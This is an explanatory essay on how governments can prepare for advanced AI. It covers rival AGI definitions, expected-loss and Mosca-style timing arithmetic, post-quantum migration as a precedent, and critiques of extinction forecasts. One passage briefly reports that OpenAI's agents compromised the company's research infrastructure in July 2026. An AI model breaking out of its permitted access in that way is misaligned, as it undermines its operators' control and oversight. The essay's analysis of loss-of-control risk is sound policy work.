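# How regulators can prepare for advanced AI that may never be built

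## What does it mean to regulate AI that may never be built?

Advanced AI is a broad term for artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than today's systems. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers, campaigners and some of those companies want governments to prepare for it. Regulators usually deal with things they can inspect, such as a drug or an aircraft, but advanced AI does not exist yet, and there is no agreed date for its arrival or proof that it will ever be built. Scholars use the term anticipatory governance for shaping rules and institutions before anyone knows a technology's effects.

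In this debate, "regulate" can mean a ban or a licence, but it often means something milder, such as making companies disclose test results, hiring officials who understand the technology, or drawing up an emergency plan. These measures differ greatly in cost and in how much a government has to assume about the future before adopting them.

### The terms and the quarrel over them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both terms describe what a system can do. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, which must be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that was good only at chemistry might therefore be transformative, while an AGI might change little because it costs too much to run or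 because the law keeps it out of hospitals and courts.

AGI causes the most trouble of the three. Helen Toner (2026), in *The Term "AGI" Is Almost Useless at This Point*, collected rival definitions. One of OpenAI's requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The researcher François Chollet's depends on whether a system can efficiently pick up skills that its training did not cover. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud. When AGI was far off, the differences hardly mattered because everyone was pointing in roughly the same direction. But AI abilities have turned out to be jagged, superb at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder, so today's best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of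 others. Toner considers superintelligence just as fuzzy, but still distant enough for the word to be useful.

The dispute over AGI became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold. Tests do not settle the matter either. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. A stricter standard is whether employers would prefer an AI to a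 person for almost any job. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was current, Benjamin Todd thought that AI clearly had not met this standard.

A statute needs a workable definition of advanced AI, because somebody has to decide whether the law applies to a given machine. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that a legal definition must not catch systems that need no regulation or miss systems that do. It must also be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. Schuett found that definitions of "AI" fail the most important of these requirements and expected a definition of general intelligence to be too vague as well. Schuett therefore proposes regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, defined as an agent's ability to iteratively improve its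 own performance. An inspector can test for a capability, although this definition still needs work, since a chess program that gets better by playing against itself seems to fit it.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reaches a similar conclusion from a sceptical starting point. They argue that a company's declaration that it has built AGI has no implications for policymakers, because it doesn't mark a sudden change in what AI systems can do or in their effects. That seems right about the declaration, but a particular capability might still call for a response.

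### Four things nobody knows

Arguments about advanced AI tend to conflate four questions: whether anyone can build such systems, when they could be built, what they would do, and whether they would be dangerous.

In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, wrote that he thought the language models of the time could not act purposefully over long periods or learn from experience in a lasting way. Ball would call a system that could do both transformative. He guessed that someone would first build one between 2029 and 2035, but would not have been at all surprised if it took much longer. Informed opinion on dates has changed a lot. Toner recalls, in the first post of her Substack newsletter, that in 2016 one writer needed 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

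People also disagree about what advanced AI systems would do if they were built. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), Toner distinguishes the question of how far current methods can go from the questions of how much AI can speed up the development of better AI and whether AI will remain a tool. A system's capability also doesn't determine how much harm it does, since a very capable system might do none if its operators keep it under control, while a competent attacker might do serious harm with a much weaker one.

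Separating the four questions matters because few policies require answers to all of them. The case for income support for people who lose their jobs to AI depends on whether and how quickly the systems replace workers, not on whether AI could escape human control. Guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, makes sense if a thief could do damage with them, whether or not the model is a step towards AGI. Regulators need hardly any answers before requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research, because the reports are meant to supply those answers.

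Other rules depend heavily on a single guess. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), would have written into law fixed thresholds of training compute, the processing power used to make a model, to determine which models mattered. According to Ball, the thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. The rule could have missed the danger even if its drafters were right about it. Ball opposed SB 1047 because of uncertainty about the timing and nature of the threat, but supported its successor, SB 53, after OpenAI released a model that could reason in the way Ball had named in advance as the warning sign.

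### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

People also use "risk" for different kinds of ignorance. In the strict sense, a risk is a possible harm that one can describe by how likely it is and how bad it would be. For example, someone who leaves their umbrella at home on a day with a 30% chance of rain risks a wet coat, and forecasters can estimate that chance from records of thousands of similar days.

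Uncertainty means knowing the possible outcomes but not how likely they are. A person buying a used car from a stranger knows that the gearbox may fail and roughly what a new one costs, but has no good way to tell how likely a failure is.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on how likely different outcomes are, or even on which outcomes are possible. Parents face it when they choose school subjects that will help their child earn a living in forty years. Some of the jobs do not exist yet, and advisers disagree about the rest.

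AI poses some risks that can be estimated, some that cannot, and some that people cannot agree how to define. Banks can count cases of a familiar fraud that criminals now commit with AI, and can estimate next year's losses. Nobody can do this for systems that do not exist, because there are no cases to count. National security analysts often calculate risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, which works tolerably well when everyone knows who the attacker is. With advanced AI, people disagree about whether the AI system itself could be the threat, so they cannot agree on what to put into the formula, let alone on the numbers.

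### Where AI stands in December 2026

Some of what sounded hypothetical two years ago is now ordinary. One good measure is whether AI can do paid freelance work from start to finish. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tests this on 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for money. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which lists the previous version at 17.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

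That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. But the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires physical labour or dealing with other people. Most jobs involve at least one of these, so the score is better evidence about projects than about whole occupations.

Companies' stated goals are the other marker. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided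 but failing 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

Much therefore remains conditional. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would advance its own development, has not happened, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get there safely. Nobody knows whether the goal will be met by March 2028, or whether a system that met it would quickly change the wider economy. Extreme loss of control is still hypothetical, but loss of control is no longer a purely theoretical worry. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

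### Three expectations and what each asks of government

People look at this record and expect very different futures. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, gives the most useful account of their disagreement. It draws on workshops and consultations with more than 300 people and distinguishes three views, which it calls mirage, normal technology and autonomous power. It warns that many people hold a mixture of these views.

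On the mirage view, AI is an oversold product with lasting limitations, and policy should focus on the people who sell it, fund it and believe in it. In a similar spirit, the AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that enthusiasts and doomsayers prop up the same vision of all-powerful machines. AI, on this view, resembles cryptocurrency or the earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. A government that held this view would prosecute fraudulent claims, protect the financial system from a bubble, buy AI only where it has been shown to work, and not let talk of superintelligence distract it from bias, labour exploitation and systems that fail.

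Those who see AI as a normal technology compare it to steam or electricity. They expect large effects, possibly on the scale of an industrial revolution, but spread over decades, because firms and public bodies have to reorganise before they benefit. They worry about mundane dangers, such as staff who trust a system more than it deserves, pilot projects that fail in messy real-world conditions, and powerful tools becoming available to more people who mean harm. On this view, government's job is mostly adoption, training, organisational learning, and human oversight wherever a failure would be serious.

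People who hold the autonomous power view think current systems may lead, within years, to AI that is far more capable than people and hard for anyone to control. They compare AI to biological evolution or pandemics. They want governments to focus on controlling the most advanced systems, on the supply of computing power and on the security of data centres. Many would prioritise these even if catastrophe were unlikely, because the losses would be so great.

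The Federation of American Scientists conducts most of its own analysis through the normal technology and autonomous power views, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so readers may want to discount its analysis somewhat. The jump in the Remote Labor Index since May is hard to square with the mirage view's claim that AI's limitations will persist. The jump doesn't weaken that view's warnings about money and hype, because investors can overpay for technology that works. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the normal technology or autonomous power view is right. Rapid gains in ability are compatible with slow adoption, and even an automated researcher delivered on schedule would reveal more about the speed of progress than about whether people could control the result.

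### Believing and planning

Officials cannot settle whether advanced AI will be built, but they can still prepare for it, because planning for an event does not require believing that it will happen. A school may hold a fire drill even if the head teacher thinks a fire very unlikely, and nobody regards the drill as a mistake when the year ends without a fire. A sensible critic would have to show that the drill took too much time or money, that it would not help in a fire, or that fires at the school are so improbable that the hour was better spent on teaching.

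Ball argues that AI policy should lay a foundation that will serve well if transformative AI arrives, "without assuming it will become a reality". Ball adds a condition that advocates of preparation sometimes overlook. Regulation is path dependent, meaning that early choices narrow later ones, so a burdensome policy requires more confidence in the forecast behind it. Halting the training of new models would require a strong case that the danger is real and near. An emergency plan for an AI system that its operators can no longer control requires a much weaker case, and an official could reasonably approve one while expecting never to use it.

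## How can risk management justify preparing for an event that may not happen?

A government that writes an emergency plan for an AI system it never expects to see still has to decide how much the plan is worth. Risk managers make such decisions by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a factory has a 2% chance of flooding this year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $20,000. A barrier that would prevent half the damage saves the owner $10,000 on average, so it is worth buying at $6,000 but not at $15,000. A dry year would not make the $6,000 purchase a mistake. Such a purchase is called a hedge, because it costs money now but reduces the loss if a feared event happens.

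### The expected-loss inequality

The same reasoning works for public measures against advanced AI, although a government has more to count than a factory owner. Let p be the probability that the feared event happens and L the loss if it does. Few hedges prevent the whole loss, so let r be the share that this one prevents. On average the hedge then saves p × r × L. It may also bring benefits, B, whether or not the event happens. For example, inspectors hired to test future systems can find security flaws in today's. On the other side are the public cost, C, which pays for things like salaries and equipment, and the cost to innovation, D, which covers useful products that arrive late or never. The hedge is worth its cost if

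p × r × L + B > C + D

Solving for p gives the break-even probability, above which the hedge is worth having:

break-even p = (C + D − B) ÷ (r × L)

Officials don't need to estimate exactly how likely the event is. They only need to judge whether it is more likely than the break-even probability, at which the expected benefit of preparing equals its cost. Even that assumes people can form a sensible view of how likely the event is.

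Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the United States produces in a year. A package of testing, reporting and emergency planning would cost the public $20 billion, plus $30 billion in lost innovation, but would bring $10 billion of benefits even without a disaster, for a net cost of $40 billion. If the package would prevent 5% of the loss, it would save $500 billion in a disaster, and the break-even probability is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. If it would prevent only 0.5% of the loss, the break-even probability is 80%.

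| Share of the loss prevented (r) | Saving if the disaster happens | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 trillion | 4% |
| 5% | $500 billion | 8% |
| 1% | $100 billion | 40% |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | 80% |
| 0.4% | $40 billion | 100% |

If the package of measures would prevent less than 0.4% of the loss, it isn't worth its cost even if the disaster is certain. So two officials who both put the chance of disaster at 20% could reach opposite decisions, because one expects the measures to prevent 5% of the loss and the other expects 0.5%. Public debate about advanced AI focuses mostly on the chance of disaster, but the share of the loss that the measures would prevent matters just as much in this calculation. That share may also be easier to learn about, since a government can rehearse an emergency plan and see what goes wrong.

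The other terms can also determine whether the package is worthwhile. If it brought $50 billion of benefits anyway, it would pay for itself even without a disaster. If it cost innovation $500 billion instead of $30 billion, the break-even probability would be 102%, so no forecast could justify it. A cost that large is conceivable. *The AI Dilemma*, which summarizes and extends earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, describes the decision as how much existential risk to accept in return for unusually fast growth. It cites a tentative 30% probability that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100. At that rate an economy would grow almost fourteenfold in a decade, and a rule that delayed the boom by even a few months would be extremely expensive. The paper also shows that the case for accepting high levels of risk weakens if the economy can grow without advanced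 AI. Either way, a hedge that slows AI down needs a much stronger justification than one that doesn't.

The inequality also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $100 billion, whereas most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, as they do when they buy insurance. The value of r could be negative, since a rule that drove developers to a country with weaker oversight might make a disaster worse. Satisfying the inequality shows only that a hedge is better than doing nothing. A cheaper measure might work equally well, and if two measures would prevent the same loss, the benefit can be counted only once.

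### Why nobody has to name a date

Officials who are asked to prepare for advanced AI tend to ask when it will arrive. Cryptographers have faced the same question about quantum computers for years, and the mathematician Michele Mosca offered a way around it. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption that protects the data, and z the number of years until somebody has a quantum computer that can break that encryption. There is a problem if

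x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, and its computers will take 8 years to convert to quantum-resistant encryption. A record sent just before the conversion finishes must stay secret until 28 years from now. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives before then, an eavesdropper who kept a copy of the record will be able to read it.

Nobody knows z, but the hospital only needs to know whether z could plausibly be less than 28. One expert might expect the machine in 2040 and another in 2050, but the hospital should start converting in either case. An expert who thinks there is only a 10% chance of the machine arriving within 28 years can use 10% as p in the expected-loss inequality.

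Most harms from advanced AI have no equivalent of the stored record, so x drops out. Regulators then only have to compare z, the time until the system arrives, with y, the time it takes to build a safeguard once the decision is made. The chance that matters is that the system arrives before the safeguard could be ready.

Suppose a government needs five years to set up a body that can test advanced AI. If it starts now, the body will be ready at the end of 2031. If it waits three years, the body will be ready at the end of 2034. Waiting will have been a mistake if advanced AI arrives in 2033, but will have done no harm if it arrives in 2045. If it arrives in 2028, the government will be unprepared either way. The danger of waiting therefore depends on the chance that advanced AI arrives between the end of 2031 and the end of 2034. Someone could put that chance at one in ten and still think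 it more likely that advanced AI will arrive after 2050 or never.

Waiting would be safe if a clear warning were sure to come at least five years ahead. The Federation of American Scientists therefore advises policymakers to ask whether the relevant evidence is likely to arrive before the risks are locked in, and whether anyone can gather it faster. Preparation might also become faster, because future AI could help write the rules and build the tests. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that people can't always leave such problems to later AI systems, because some arise early and some chances to deal with them close early.

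### The case of post-quantum cryptography

Governments have already acted on this reasoning at considerable scale. Much of the internet's security depends on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two methods that let computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Both rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers were thought unable to solve in a useful amount of time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly, but nobody has yet built one. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods with others based on problems that researchers believe are hard for both ordinary and quantum computers.

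The threat from quantum computers begins before one that can break today's encryption exists, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". According to The Hacker News (2026), a 2022 national security memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving the whole US government to post-quantum cryptography. In December 2022, President Biden signed the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which the law firm Skadden (2026) describes as further support for the transition.

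President Trump moved the dates forward on June 22, 2026, with Executive Order 14412. The order (Federal Register, 2026) covers federal agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems, except national security systems, which have a separate timetable. Agencies must use post-quantum methods to establish secret keys by the end of 2030 and to make digital signatures by the end of 2031. The order gives no reason for the extra year, but a possible reason follows from Mosca's inequality. Key establishment protects secrets, which a spy can copy now and decrypt later. A digital signature proves who sent a message or wrote a program, and a forger would usually need the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so x is close to zero.

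Much of the hedge is dull administrative work. Each agency had 30 days to name a migration lead, and must review its inventory of important systems and submit a plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the technical standards, must finish a trial migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027. Officials must also propose a rule that would require contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

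NIST's guidance followed in October. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the vulnerable standards and their replacements. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Ivezic also maintains a timeline of migration milestones in 24 jurisdictions and remarks that regulators keep setting earlier dates (*PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, 2026).

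A second reason to hurry appeared on December 2, 2026, when the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, advised operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the advice came 30 days before the start of a rule requiring new purchases for those systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms. The agency referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government.

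Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The companies have not published their methods, but they said there was no immediate threat to the public. British officials had said much the same, according to a report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

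The June order cites only the threat from quantum computers as the reason for the migration. Nobody has built the quantum computer that the migration was meant to guard against, but the migration now protects against weaknesses that AI has found. B in the inequality was therefore larger than planned. This was partly luck, which officials can't count on when they budget, but replacing old systems that nobody has properly mapped often proves useful for more than one reason.

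The new standards may also be weaker than their designers hoped. Anthropic had published papers on November 30, also produced with unreleased models, about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. The papers describe a quantum attack that would in theory be faster than every known method on sufficiently large versions of the problem. On the versions in use, the attack is far slower than existing methods, which are already too slow to be practical. It would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), which cites the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. Some early coverage connected these papers with the NSA's advice, but Anthropic says the weaknesses the companies disclosed to the government are unrelated.

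CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) warns that the attack will probably improve, and leaves open whether it will ever threaten real systems. The group still recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. NIST has already chosen a backup standard, HQC, based on different mathematics. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain risk, because it includes both a protective measure and a plan in case that measure fails.

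Lead times also proved more flexible than the official timetables suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish migrating their own systems several years from now, but they are aiming for the first half of 2027 instead. Other organizations will find it harder to speed up. The NSA's advice includes sorting through equipment that its owners cannot patch, and a security executive quoted by Otto worries that operators of critical infrastructure may lack the money and staff to keep up.

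The reasoning about timing applies fairly well to advanced AI, but the confidence in the remedy does not. Cryptographers know which machine threatens their systems, how it would do damage and roughly what to replace those systems with. Nobody has a comparable remedy for an AI system that escapes its operators' control, so r is harder to estimate for AI and probably lower.

### Published estimates of justified spending

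In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use for things like road safety, implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. They think governments can justify this spending without relying on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. Longtermists often argue that governments should try much harder to prevent human extinction because so many people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument implies people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on that. They conclude that longtermists should aim for catastrophe policy guided by cost-benefit analysis.

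Preparation can be worth its cost even without counting future generations. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost. A programme that reduced every American's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore be worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion across 340 million people. (This is an illustration, not a figure from Shulman and Thornley.) As with the invented package above, the hard part is finding a programme that would achieve that reduction.

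Jones (2025) applies the same logic to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, beginning with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect spent about 4% of its gross domestic product, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones writes that many experts believe catastrophic risks from advanced AI over the next decade are at least that large.

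Jones then calculates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP every year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones also checked this rough calculation with a formal model, and reports in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the scenarios and parameter combinations considered, even with no value placed on future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year.

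Some of these sums do not depend on machines with goals of their own. In one of the two versions of existential risk in Jones's slides, bad actors might use a future AI model to design an extremely lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms.

The 5% figure is best treated as an upper limit, because it is what people would pay to remove the whole 1% risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of that risk, the same arithmetic would justify 0.5% of GDP a year. The value of a life used here is also uncertain. Economists derive such values largely from small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs, and people's incomes limit what they can pay to avoid a large one. The Covid comparison shows how much Americans gave up but not whether that was wise, and they were responding to a virus that was already killing people. Jones's more cautious result, at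 least 1% of GDP, rests on a model and is the better guide, though it still depends on there being enough useful projects to fund.

### Pascal's mugging

By this arithmetic, if the loss is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until the fortune, multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal assigns to the story being true, is worth more than the wallet.

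A campaigner could treat a finance ministry in the same way. In the illustration above, the package that prevents 5% of the loss has a break-even probability of 8%. If the campaigner claims that the loss would be a million times larger, because it would include everyone who might ever live, the break-even probability falls to eight in a hundred million. Hardly anyone could be confident that the chance of disaster is lower than that. The ministry would have to pay for the package, and for any other package whose sponsor could tell a sufficiently terrible story. (Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is even more exposed to such stories, because it ignores probabilities altogether.)

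The mugging doesn't clearly favour regulation, however. An opponent of the package can describe an equally vast loss caused by regulating, such as a plague that only an unregulated AI would have cured in time. If tiny probabilities of enormous losses count in full, the answer depends on what losses each side can imagine, so there is good reason to distrust the method in such cases.

One remedy is a probability floor, below which a decision-maker treats the chance of an event as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed a floor of one in 10,000. People do something like this when they ignore the risk of being hit by a meteorite. But any floor is arbitrary, and the result depends on how one divides the risk. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this decade has a chance of about one in 3.65 million on any given day. An official who applied Buffon's floor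 day by day would ignore it for the whole decade. A floor therefore has to apply to the full period that a policy covers, and preferably to similar risks taken together.

Another remedy is to limit L. Cost-benefit analysis does this without a special rule, because it assigns each existing person a finite value. At $10 million per life, the loss of every American is about $3.4 quadrillion. With that as L, the package that prevents 5% of the loss breaks even at a probability of about one in 4,000, and the campaigner can't lower that figure by describing a worse catastrophe. This is a large part of the appeal of Shulman and Thornley's approach. But this limit puts no value on the people who would never be born. Someone might also object that a sum over individual lives ignores how especially terrible it would be for one generation to end everything that earlier ones had built.

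Risk management can justify preparing for advanced AI because the estimated probabilities are not tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade, and the experts whom Jones cites put the catastrophic risk at 0.3% or more. Governments routinely plan for less likely events. American nuclear regulators, for instance, use a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If the experts are even roughly right, decisions about AI belong with ordinary safety decisions.

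That reply addresses only p, the chance of catastrophe, but the expected saving from a hedge also depends on r, the share of the loss it would prevent. Suppose p is 1% and a proposed reporting form would prevent one ten-thousandth of the loss. The expected saving is then one millionth of the loss, and anyone who defends the form by pointing to the size of the catastrophe is repeating the mugger's argument. They have to explain who would read the form and how those readers could act on it in time.

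## Can the probability of such events be estimated?

Treating advanced AI as an ordinary safety problem makes sense if experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are roughly right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has good grounds for believing they are. In their view, estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are guesses that look like measurements because they are expressed as numbers.

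They object only to governments using extinction estimates to justify costly measures, above all restrictions on AI development. They don't mind researchers forecasting extinction or companies using the results, and they think governments can benefit from forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects. Part of their reason is political, since a government has to justify costly measures to the people who bear the cost, but most of the essay is about the estimates themselves.

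### Where a probability could come from

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is from past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. In 2015, someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to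 know.

A good theory can make it possible to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, give a rough idea of how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

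The remaining method is personal judgement, in which a forecaster weighs everything they know and gives a probability such as 2%. If neither past cases nor theory supports the number, the judgement has little basis. Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach mainly excuses forecasters from explaining their reasoning.

The argument is strong against estimates of extinction but weaker against estimates of more ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid resembles many past events, including cyberattacks and blackouts, so an official could publicly defend a rough estimate of its likelihood. A regulator therefore has to know exactly which event a probability describes before accepting or dismissing it.

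### Can a track record make up for a missing explanation?

People trust some forecasters who can't explain their numbers, because those forecasters have often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record can't justify the same trust when the events are rare.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, such as a one-in-a-million event. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher?

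Showing F's advantage over G would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome. So many are needed because F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. Even on those, F's average advantage under the log score is only around 0.01, or about 0.0001 averaged over all events. Luck affects the scores far more, and its effect on an average declines only with the square root of the number of forecasts.

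That result depends largely on the set-up, however, in which F and G answer different questions and 99% of the questions are about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand would be enough to tell them apart under the log score. Large overestimates are even easier to detect. Someone who puts 1% on each of 300 unrelated events expects about three of them to happen. If each one's real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will, and a forecaster whose 1% was correct would see that result only about 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such overestimates "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody can find 300 unrelated events that resemble extinction by AI, so the missing reference class is again the problem.

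They also think the estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The log score also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Anyone unsure whether the chance is 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to report a number near 1%.

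### The 2022 tournament and its results so far

The most elaborate attempt to forecast these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. They could not be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organizers rewarded them for predicting each other's forecasts on the long-run questions.

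The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, even though they argued for months and could earn money by persuading others. Who took part may explain some of the gap, since 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction.

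The institute then had a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about the danger work through the question together. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. Such a large gap between informed people who have heard each other's arguments is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the numbers mostly reflect what people already believed.

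Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*, the institute scored 38 of the 172 questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

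This weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They suggested that anyone who gives the tournament any weight should prefer the superforecasters, because past research had found that subject experts forecast less well. On the resolved questions overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and on AI the experts were better. That doesn't show the experts are also right about extinction, because the institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on any of the long-run risks it examined.

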